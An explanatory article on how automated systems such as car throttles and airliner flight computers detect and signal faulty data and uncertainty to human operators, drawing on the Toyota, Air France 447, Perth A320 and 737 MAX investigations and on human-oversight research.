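# How automated systems signal uncertainty and faulty data to the people who oversee them

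## What it means for a machine to tell its operator it may be wrong

Automated systems fly aircraft, balance power grids, read medical scans and answer questions. In most serious uses, a person called the operator watches the system and can correct, override or stop it. When a system fails, the first evidence is often inside the system itself: two sensors give conflicting readings, an input falls outside the conditions the system was designed for, or the software's estimate of its own accuracy is low. Warning lights, alarms, error bounds and confidence scores are meant to bring that evidence to the operator. Whether they succeed depends on both engineering and psychology, because operators may not act on a warning they don't believe.

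### Two sensors in one pedal

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the accelerator pedal, and a computer opens the throttle valve to match. With only one sensor, a fault could make the engine produce power the driver hadn't requested, so Toyota fitted two. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), written for the US road-safety regulator after reports of cars speeding up by themselves, describes what happens when the two disagree. The computer checks that one sensor's voltage exceeds the other's by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 volts. If the difference is outside that range, the computer lights a warning lamp on the dashboard and stores a trouble code that a mechanic can read later. It also enters a "limp home" mode, which limits the throttle to about 15 degrees of opening and closes it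 when the driver brakes.

Storing the code counts as detection, because a cross-check (a comparison of independent sources for the same quantity) has found a mismatch. Limiting the throttle is an automatic response and part of the decision logic, the rules or model a system uses to choose its output or action. The lamp is the signal, which is whatever the operator sees, hears or reads about the problem.

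One defective pedal showed that the three need not occur together. A driver who had complained to the regulator still had the part, and NASA's engineers took it apart. They found that a tin whisker 1.9 millimetres long had grown from one sensor's output to the other's, causing a short circuit. When the engineers reproduced the short, the car's behaviour depended on what had happened since the fault appeared and on how fast the driver pushed the pedal.

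| Events since the short | Pedal pressed | Detection (code stored) | Response (throttle limited) | Signal (lamp lit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short appears while driving | Either way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignition off and on again | Slowly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third drive cycle | Quickly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third drive cycle | Slowly | Yes | No | No |
| Battery disconnected and reconnected | Quickly | No | Yes | No |
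| Battery disconnected and reconnected | Slowly | No | No | No |

In the fifth row, some part of the software must have reacted to the mismatch, since it limited the throttle, but it stored no code and lit no lamp. Toyota also built in a safeguard that works without detecting a fault at all. When the driver's foot is off the pedal, the computer cuts the fuel once the engine passes 2,500 revolutions per minute, whatever the cause, to protect against faults that no code has caught. The pedal never produced a lit lamp without a stored code, but other systems often give warnings without detecting a problem. For example, a chatbot's standing notice that its answers may contain mistakes appears under both right and wrong answers.

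None of this explains the crashes that prompted the inquiry. Releasing the pedal closed the throttle in every test, the brakes worked, and the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused the large unintended accelerations. The same separation has had far worse results in aviation, where the Boeing 737 MAX acted on data from a faulty sensor while the alert meant to tell pilots that the sensors disagreed did not work.

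### Is the line between acting and telling a clean one?

A fair objection to this sorting is that somebody has to decide how large a mismatch must be before the lamp comes on. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe treated the warning threshold of a cockpit traffic display as a setting that trades misses (faults with no signal) against false alarms (signals with no fault).

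Refusals are even harder to classify as either actions or messages. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a probability fixed in advance. If the set holds one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. Handing a case to a person is called deferral, and here the short list is both an action and a message. Even limp home mode communicates something, because a driver whose car will hardly accelerate learns that something is wrong even without a warning lamp.

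Acting and telling still have different tests, even where one event does both, and a system could pass either test and fail the other. A response is tested by what the system then does, and a signal by what the operator can then do. For the conformal scheme, testing the response means measuring how often the system is right on the cases it keeps. The guarantee covers all cases taken together, so a designer would have to check the single-answer cases separately. Testing the signal means measuring whether people choose better with the short list than without it, and Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks they do.

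The signal test also applies to setting a threshold. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* quotes an industrial definition that reserves the word "alarm" for a condition "requiring a response", so the operator's next action is part of what the term means. The distinction therefore gives two questions to ask of each component, rather than sorting components into categories. A good answer to one question is not evidence about the other.

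### Uncertainty, non-conformity and calibration

Uncertainty is how likely a system's output is to be wrong, or how far off it may be. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but won't help anyone predict the roll of a fair die. The paper's running example is an image classifier that names enemy vehicles for a military analyst. Aleatoric uncertainty should be high when a picture resembles the training images but lacks the features that distinguish two vehicle types. A vehicle in a camouflage pattern the enemy has only just introduced should produce high epistemic uncertainty, and the analyst should then disregard the label.

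A single percentage does not show this difference. Suppose the classifier gives two vehicle types 50% each. In evidential learning, one technique that Tomsett and colleagues discuss, the model outputs a measure of the evidence for each type, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probabilities). Parameters of 2 and 2 give each type an average probability of 50%, as do 200 and 200, but the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. The larger parameters mean the model has ample evidence that the two types are equally likely, and a sharper photograph might settle the case. If the parameters are small, the model has hardly any evidence, and the analyst needs another source. In practice, it is difficult to get a model to estimate accurately how far a new input lies from its training data.

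A non-conformity is a reading, input or state that breaks an expectation. It is a piece of evidence, whereas uncertainty is a quantity. Pedal voltages outside their permitted band are a non-conformity, but they do not on their own show which sensor is at fault or how wrong the throttle command might be. Readings that conform can also be false, because a cross-check tests only whether two sources agree. NASA engineers worked out pairs of electrical faults that would keep both pedal voltages within the band while producing a command for anything up to full throttle. The computer would have stored no fault code, because the false reading looked like an ordinary press of the pedal. Such a pair needs exact resistances in the right places and, for most of the combinations, both faults within half a second of each other. The engineers found no sign of one in real cars.

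A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator find the wrong answers. The term can also apply to a person's trust. Tomsett and colleagues use it to mean matching that trust to how trustworthy the system is, which a well-calibrated machine does not guarantee.

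### What the operator needs besides a signal

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a pseudo-option.
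- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion takes this away, and so may a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. Someone who shares the bias of an unfair admissions system will not correct it.

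Signals mainly serve epistemic access. They cannot create causal power, though bad timing can waste it. Sterz and colleagues point out that a few seconds' notice may be too little to understand a warning, and that an override available for a split second may be too brief to use. Signals also don't supply everything else the operator has to know. Some of the complaints in the Toyota inquiry suggested that drivers did not know that they could shift to neutral without harming the car, or that pumping the brakes could weaken them. Those drivers had causal power but lacked the knowledge to use it, and a brighter warning lamp would not have given them that knowledge.

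The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight in which a drone crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an operator who never received the evidence is not fully answerable for failing to act on it. That matters wherever the law assigns a person to oversee a machine, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. The two views can lead to different judgments, since an operator might meet all four conditions and still fail to stop a fault that moves too fast. But the four conditions can guide someone designing a display before any harm has occurred, when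 the outcome test gives little help. Gaube and colleagues themselves say that the capacity to intervene depends on understanding and causal influence, and that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 fault-free hours. The operator will hear 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

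That share is the alarm's predictive value: true alarms divided by all alarms. It depends on how common the fault is as well as on the detector. If faults came in 1 hour in 100, the same device would have a predictive value of 50%. At the original fault rate, perfect detection would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because the false alarms come from the many fault-free hours. To make half the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 1 fault-free hour in 1,000. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* similarly argues that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

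Designers usually accept frequent false alarms because they consider a miss worse. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the many false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe gives the approach some support. When they lowered the threshold of their traffic alert, misses fell from 10 to 4 and false alarms rose from 10 to 16. The student pilots complied less with the alert but did better at their flying task, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified. However, more than half of the passing aircraft were real conflicts, so about 72% of the alerts were true even at the low threshold, which makes the result weak evidence about alarms that are true 9% of the time.

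People's responses to unreliable alarms are better documented. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four laboratory experiments in which 256 participants used an alarm system for a quality-control task while doing other tasks. The experiments varied the alarms' predictive value, the share of alarms that were true, from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check an alarm and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most adopted strategies that left a significant number unanswered, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Earlier studies had found that people either treated every alarm the same way, ignoring or obeying them all, or answered about as large a share of alarms as they believed to be true, which is called probability matching.

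With either habit, the operator in the worked example would miss most of the faults. One who answers 9% of the alarms, unable to tell which are true, will catch about 9 of the 100 faults, and one who ignores them all will catch none. Yet ignoring such alarms is not clearly irrational. With ten false alarms for every true one, answering them all is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless response. In a nuclear plant it surely does, but a tired crew on a small boat may judge differently at the time. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts how a trawler's crew switched off the flood alarm after false alarms kept waking them. The trawler flooded off Scotland in 2016, and three fishermen drowned. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies that examined alerts.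 Thirty found mainly negative effects, and some described hospital staff disabling alarms on purpose.

The most useful finding in Manzey and colleagues is that the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically when participants could check an alarm against the underlying data. This held even when checking took more effort, though a heavier workload from other tasks did make a difference. For the pedal, that would be a reason to show a mechanic, and perhaps even a driver, the two readings beside the lamp.

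The false-alarm rate only partly explains whether people comply with warnings. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings in both the more and the less reliable condition, and some other simulator studies have found similar compliance at quite different false-alarm rates. Trust is also only a partial explanation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of 0.45 between people's trust in an automated adviser and their compliance with it, which leaves nearly 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained.

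### Obeying an alarm and relying on silence

In 2001, the engineering researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator depends on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the reliant operator as someone who turns to other tasks and counts on the automation to report any problem.

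In the worked example, ten out of eleven alarms are false, while silence is wrong in only 1 hour out of almost 99,000. An operator would be right to doubt the alarms and trust the silence, but doing both is dangerous. Someone who has stopped watching the process because they trust the silence has no other information to help them tell a real alarm from another false one.

According to Meyer's theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, independently of each other. The evidence reviewed by Manzey and colleagues is divided, and in several experiments false alarms reduced both. Too much reliance can also cause errors. In simulated cancer screening, *The message matters* found that participants missed more cancers when a computer aid advised against recalling the patient than when it advised recall. When a system wrongly gives an explicit all-clear, the operator can do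 worse than with no aid.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It differs from overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats as behaviour, such as a programmer accepting suggested code with a security hole that they have the expertise to reject. Proposed causes of overreliance include automation bias and the wish to save time, which does not require bias.

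Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to move their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can breed what psychologists call learned carelessness. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. A signal of uncertainty therefore arrives when the system's record has given the operator reason to stop checking. Sterz and colleagues discuss having the operator think a case through before seeing the machine's answer, or at least before settling on a final decision. Forcing people to think first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer somewhat, but it also makes them like the system less.

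## Air France 447 and the airspeed fault the computers did not report

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, begins the sequence of events with ice crystals that probably blocked the tubes measuring airspeed. The blockage lasted about a minute. Two sets of computers detected the inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and changed the control mode, but no cockpit message in the first minute clearly reported the inconsistency.

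### The first minute

The A330 calculates its airspeed from the difference between two pressures. Heated, forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the surrounding air. If ice crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can clear them, they build up inside, and the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure. The calculated speed then drops although the aircraft has not slowed down. In an example from the BEA, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show 97. The altitude reading would also fall by about 300 feet, because the computers correct it for speed. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

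The aircraft has three independent speed systems, so a cross-check can reject one that disagrees with the other two. The guidance computers, which run the autopilot, need at least two valid sources. The flight control computers, which turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, run their own checks. One of these is designed to detect when several probes are blocked at once. If the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a control mode called alternate law. This mode lacks normal law's protection against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilots have to rely on a stall warning.

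The captain had left the cockpit for a rest period eight minutes before the probes froze. Two copilots were at the controls, one flying and the other monitoring.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Copilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and the controls change to alternate law | Flying pilot takes manual control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:10 | Speed on the left display drops sharply, automatic thrust disconnects and the guidance bars vanish | Flying pilot makes large inputs to correct a roll |
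| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly | Monitoring pilot asks "What is that?" |
| 2:10:16 | Speed displays still wrong | Monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:18 to 2:10:25 | Climb reaches about 6,000 feet per minute | Monitoring pilot reads out failure messages in a disorganised way |
| After 2:10:25 | Aircraft keeps climbing | Monitoring pilot tells the other several times to descend, and he lowers the nose, but not enough |
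| 2:10:36 | Left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | Flying pilot is still correcting the climb |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds | Flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, and within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting it was outside the limits within which it could keep flying. About fifteen seconds into the long stall warning, all three speed displays agreed again, at 185 knots. The original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was now stalling. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the sea less than three minutes later.

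### Messages about consequences

The A330 lists faults on a central screen with room for seven lines of messages. Airlines train crews to read it as soon as they have the flight path under control, because it normally helps them analyse a failure and organise a response. In the first minute on flight 447, the screen listed what the aircraft had lost, including the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the protections of normal law. The BEA found that several systems had detected the airspeed fault behind these losses, but their failure messages covered only its effects on those systems. As with some of the Toyota pedal faults, the systems detected the fault and responded to it but failed to signal it to the people in control. Here, though, the crew received plenty of messages in that minute, all describing how the systems had responded.

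When the flight controls changed to alternate law, the screen showed a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82 but no minimum, which may have misled the crew. According to the BEA, a crew without a reliable speed reading might conclude that flying too fast was the main danger and pull the nose up in response. The speed scale could give the same impression, since in cruise the upper limit is about ten knots above the current speed, while the lowest recommended speed is thirty knots below the current speed and barely visible. The flying pilot reduced thrust just before the long stall warning. He later said he had the impression that "we have speed", and he moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. These actions fit a belief that the aircraft was too fast, though the investigators could not establish what he thought.

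The messages also replaced one another quickly as the computers reordered them by priority. The monitoring pilot found no instructions in them and switched the other pilot's display to the third speed source. This was a reasonable attempt to give his colleague valid data, but it prolonged the false reading because the original source was about to recover and the third was still wrong. A message identifying the faulty sources might have saved him from guessing. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the long stall warning.

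### A stall warning that stopped and guidance that returned

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work, so if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The rule is meant to prevent false alarms. On flight 447, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots when the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, so the rule silenced the warning during a real stall. The long warning stopped just as the captain returned to the cockpit.

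From then on, the warning encouraged the wrong action. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, as recovery required, the angle of attack fell, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. When he raised the nose, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped. The BEA counted ten restarts after 2:11:45, and at least twice the pilot responded by pulling the nose up. It also judged that by the time the captain returned, it was doubtless too late to recover. The intermittent warning therefore does more to explain why the captain did not recognise the stall than why the stall began.

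Ice had interfered with the earlier warnings too. The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to sound. With all three Mach readings falsely low, the trigger jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut short warnings that should have lasted several seconds. The crew heard fragments that were easy to dismiss. They had no display of the angle of attack, and the stall speed mark had disappeared from the speed scale when the computers rejected the speed readings. Apart from the shaking of the aircraft, the audible warning was the only specific indication of a stall.

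The flight director, which draws two crossed bars in the middle of the main display, caused a different problem. A pilot who follows the bars flies the path the guidance computers have calculated. When the computers lose their valid speeds, the bars vanish, but the flight director stays switched on. The bars return automatically once at least two speed sources have been valid again for about a second, while the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

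On flight 447 the bars vanished and returned several times. They came back in a mode for holding a rate of climb, first 6,000 feet per minute and later 1,400, instead of the cruising altitude. Only small text on the display showed the change, and neither pilot called it out. Just before the long stall warning began, the bars indicated slightly more nose-up. The BEA thought the flying pilot was probably trying to follow them, possibly believing that they would keep the plane at its cruising level. It noted that their reappearance "implies that the indications that they display are valid". The computers had checked only that enough of their sources agreed, but a pilot could easily take the bars' return to mean that their instructions were safe to follow.

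### The investigators' conditions for a usable signal

The BEA also identified conditions that must hold for a crew to react to a sudden fault as the designers expect. The first is that the signs are noticeable enough to draw pilots away from what they are doing. The autopilot alarm met this condition, but it drew attention to the autopilot, and the falling speed was far less noticeable. The stall warning was loud, but neither pilot ever mentioned it. Research cited by the BEA found that people under heavy workload can fail to register a sound, especially one that conflicts with what they see, so the investigators could not rule out that the pilots never identified the warning.

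The signs must also be credible and relevant. The stall warning had little credibility because it came in fragments and then sounded while the flight director bars pointed up. It may also have seemed irrelevant, because a pilot who thought the aircraft was still in normal law would believe that it could not stall. The monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the flying pilot may not have taken in what it meant.

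Next, the crew must be able to identify the problem quickly enough to choose the right action. No message in the first minute named the speed fault, but the monitoring pilot announced the loss of the speeds eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the other pilot noticed it too. A dedicated message would arguably have given them no new information. The BEA was less sure, because the pilots' words did not prove that they had understood the extent of the fault, and the many other messages made the failure look much more complicated. A single message naming the cause could have shown that the other failures all followed from it. It is less clear that such a message would have stopped the climb, since the flying pilot began pulling the nose up within seconds.

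The BEA's fourth condition is that pilots have practised the immediate actions until they become reflexes. Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed required the crew to switch off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, and to set a known pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. Both had practised an unreliable-speed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the failure messages they saw on Flight 447.

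Finally, no other signal should suggest a different action or force the crew to rethink the situation first. The cockpit failed this condition most clearly, because the guidance bars pointed up and the speed limit warned only of going too fast. The last two conditions concern the pilots' preparation and the rest of the cockpit, so a designer could not meet them by improving a single warning.

### How other crews coped

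The BEA compared reports and statements from crews in seventeen similar events to find out whether other crews had reacted the same way. The crews generally had difficulty analysing the situation and rarely called for the unreliable-speed procedure. Some said the number of warnings made it hard to choose a procedure. Others saw no use for a procedure titled "unreliable" when they were sure the speeds were wrong. The crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many considered it inconsistent with the situation.

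A separate study of thirteen cases of faulty speed readings in cruise, on A330s and the related A340, found no evidence that any crew had carried out the procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and every crew re-engaged the autopilot. Apart from deliberate descents, altitude generally varied by no more than about a thousand feet. In two cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

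Poor diagnosis was common in the comparison, so it is hard to blame it on the pilots of flight 447. Poor signals alone cannot explain the loss of control, though, because that was uncommon. The BEA's simulation supports this, since it showed that without the flying pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

The investigators called his inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributed them partly to the shock of the disconnection and to a lack of practice. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They had practiced stalls at low altitude, when they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Pilot training also taught that flying too fast and flying too slowly were equal stall dangers, and associated shaking with both, although the A330 shakes only on the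 approach to a stall.

Coordination between the pilots also broke down. The captain had left without formally naming his replacement, and the less experienced copilot was implicitly in charge. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and called for a descent. His calls were vague, but the BEA considered them sufficient in the short term if the flying pilot had fully acted on them. The monitoring pilot then went back to looking for the fault. The flying pilot never said what flight path he was aiming for, and on this aircraft one pilot cannot easily see the other's stick movements.

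Earlier incidents should have exposed part of the problem. Airlines, Airbus and regulators had exchanged information about frozen probes and were replacing some models. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no crew had gone badly off course. They did not identify that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure, even though their safety case depended on it.

The BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to study whether crews should get a dedicated warning when this kind of monitoring detects a fault. It also asked for reviews of the flight director's automatic return and the 60-knot limit on the stall warning, and asked EASA to determine when a stall warning must be visual as well as audible. Other recommendations covered the use of surprise in training, manual flying and the choice of a relief captain.

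### An alert below the engine messages

An incident in Australia showed that a message about disagreeing data can still fail. On 12 September 2015, an Airbus A320 climbed out of Perth with blocked drain holes in its Pitot probes. Water had collected in the probes, and all three speed systems gave wrong readings at various times. The autothrust disconnected at about 8,000 feet, and the autopilot disconnected ten seconds later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the incident as AO-2015-107.

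This aircraft produced a message about the air data disagreement itself, "NAV ADR DISAGREE". But the A320's screen also had room for only seven lines, and Airbus had ranked engine cautions above navigation and air data cautions. The bad air data triggered messages about an engine control mode, which pushed the alert off the bottom of the screen. In a later notice, the ATSB (2019) said that the hidden alert had the more immediate safety implications.

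The pilots were busy with manual flying, radio calls and the engine messages, and did not mention the alert until almost eight and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Under the procedure, they had to compare the three airspeeds. By then the water no longer affected the readings, and the first officer read out "two-fifty, two-fifty, two-fifty". According to the procedure, if the speeds agreed, the disagreement had to be in the angle of attack, and there was a "risk of undue stall warning". The captain followed this reasoning correctly but reached the wrong conclusion.

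A stall warning sounded about an hour later, as the aircraft turned towards the runway at 2,550 feet. The captain continued the turn and repeatedly called "disregard" until the warning stopped after six seconds. The aircraft landed safely, but the warning was genuine, and the crew had dismissed it because an earlier procedure had prepared them to expect a false one. Twelve minutes before the warning, during the descent, they had seen a speed disagreement and changed the captain's data source, but they did not revise their diagnosis.

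The alert was ambiguous as well as low in priority. In another notice, the ATSB (2019) pointed out that a disagreement in either airspeed or angle of attack could trigger the alert, and the alert did not show which. Pilots following the procedure had to work out the source from readings taken after the computers had detected the disagreement. If a short fault had cleared by then, the alert could mislead them even if it was at the top of the screen.

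### Airbus's changes

Airbus told the ATSB in August 2018 that it would move the alert above the engine messages, so that a crew in the same situation would see it immediately. In January 2019 it said it would also remove the line about an undue stall warning, which it said applied only to theoretical cases. Removing the line would not make the fault easier to diagnose, but according to the ATSB, a crew who still wrongly blamed the angle of attack would then have no on-screen reason to ignore a stall warning.

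Airbus also planned a more direct signal for the A320 family, starting with new aircraft in 2019 and with retrofits for suitable older ones. In an event like the one at Perth, the screen should show a red warning, "NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN", and direct the crew to the unreliable-speed procedure. The warning names the uncertain quantity, and in Airbus's colour scheme red, unlike amber, means that immediate action is needed. This is close to what the BEA had asked EASA to consider, and it links the fault to the procedure, a connection the crew of flight 447 never made.

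Aircraft can also give the crew a better airspeed reading instead of only warning them about a bad one. In 2025, Airbus's *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* described a function that identifies a sensor giving wrong information and removes its readings from the pilots' displays. If all the Pitot probes are wrong, the aircraft calculates a "backup airspeed" from other sensors. On the A350, the computers compare five sources: three main air data systems, a standby system and the backup. The backup comes from the aircraft's weight and angle of attack at low speed and from pressure sensors in the engines at high speed, so ice in the Pitot probes should not affect it.

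On the older design, a pilot had to find the good source by hand, as the monitoring pilot on flight 447 tried to do. On the A350, the computers choose the source, and the autopilot can stay on with only two valid sources. But pilots need to understand what the computers are doing, especially if they decide to override the choice.

### An A350 crew with the newer displays

An Air France flight from Osaka to Paris tested part of this design on 28 May 2023. BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) describes how the crew were returning to Osaka because of weather radar faults when the aircraft's nose cone collapsed. A falcon strike at an unknown date had very likely damaged the cone. Its collapse disturbed the airflow over the speed probes, and the pilots heard a thud and a loud rush of air.

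Within about a minute, the other crew had compared their speeds and found the same figure on both main displays. They also read a message that the flight control computers had rejected multiple air data sources. The crew of flight 447 received no such message in the minute before their aircraft stalled. The other crew's autopilot kept working, so they could discuss the fault without also having to fly manually. About twenty minutes later, when the captain's speed display became unstable, they carried out the unreliable-speed procedure and declared an emergency.

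The approach was harder because the displayed speeds dropped suddenly and differed markedly when the flaps extended at about 200 knots. Surprised, the crew selected the backup speed on the first officer's side, disconnected the automatic systems and flew manually. They landed safely at 248 tonnes, 41 tonnes above the normal maximum.

The good outcome is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the crew of flight 447 would have fared with the same equipment. The A350 had four pilots in the cockpit, and they already knew from the noise that something was damaged. The aircraft also never lost more than three of its five speed sources at once, so the computers never had to display the backup automatically, which is the design's last safeguard.

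The incident also exposed gaps in what the pilots could know. The switch they used changes the speed on a pilot's display but not the data used by the autopilot, so the two can differ. An alert covers this case, and under its procedure the crew must not use the autopilot on that side. The BEA found that the flight control computers could reuse a rejected source once it became valid again, contrary to the manual. On this flight, the control mode switched back and forth between normal and alternate law.

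The pilots had trouble finding the tables of pitch and thrust. Airbus had left them out of the main procedure because it thought pilots were highly unlikely to need them, and Air France had removed a shortcut from its electronic documents. The approach table stopped at 210 tonnes, so the crew had to extrapolate.

The crew's conversion training had covered the backup speed in a single simulator demonstration, in which the sources failed outright one after another. Over Japan, by contrast, the computers rejected some sources and later accepted them again, and the captain's display automatically changed its data source thirteen times.

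## The Boeing 737 MAX and the sensor alert that did not work

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX 8, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both aircraft, one of a pair of sensors gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. An alert should have told the pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on either aircraft. MCAS kept acting on the faulty reading while the crews tried to work out what was wrong, whereas the computers on Air France flight 447 had stopped using the faulty airspeeds and left the flying to the pilots.

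### Two vanes, and a function that used one

The 737 MAX has a small metal vane on each side of its nose, which turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack. Computers use the readings to help calculate airspeed and altitude and to trigger the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the pilots' control columns. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a faulty vane can put wrong speeds and altitudes on the displays and send bad data to the flight controls.

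MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was new to the 737. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher up, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the original design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS became active when a pilot was flying manually, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack measured by one vane exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If the vane was stuck at a false high reading, this cycle could continue as long as the flaps were up.

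Engineers at Boeing had raised the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, quotes one who asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either accident. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that other systems would react to such a fault and that MCAS needed no redesign. The version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used two sensors.

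Boeing also considered and rejected a warning light for MCAS. The light would have come on if MCAS failed to activate, so it would probably have stayed off on the accident flights, where MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. But it would have shown pilots that MCAS existed. In March 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual.

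### How the alert came to depend on an optional dial

The "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which was separate from MCAS, was meant to appear on the pilots' displays when the angles measured by the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. It had been standard on the previous generation of 737s since 2006, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX. Airlines could buy a dial that showed the angle of attack itself, but fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one. The House Committee traced how the standard alert came to depend on this optional dial.

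| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A review by Boeing and its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, ties the alert to the dial |
| November 2014 | After a query from Collins, Boeing decides that the alert should not depend on the dial |
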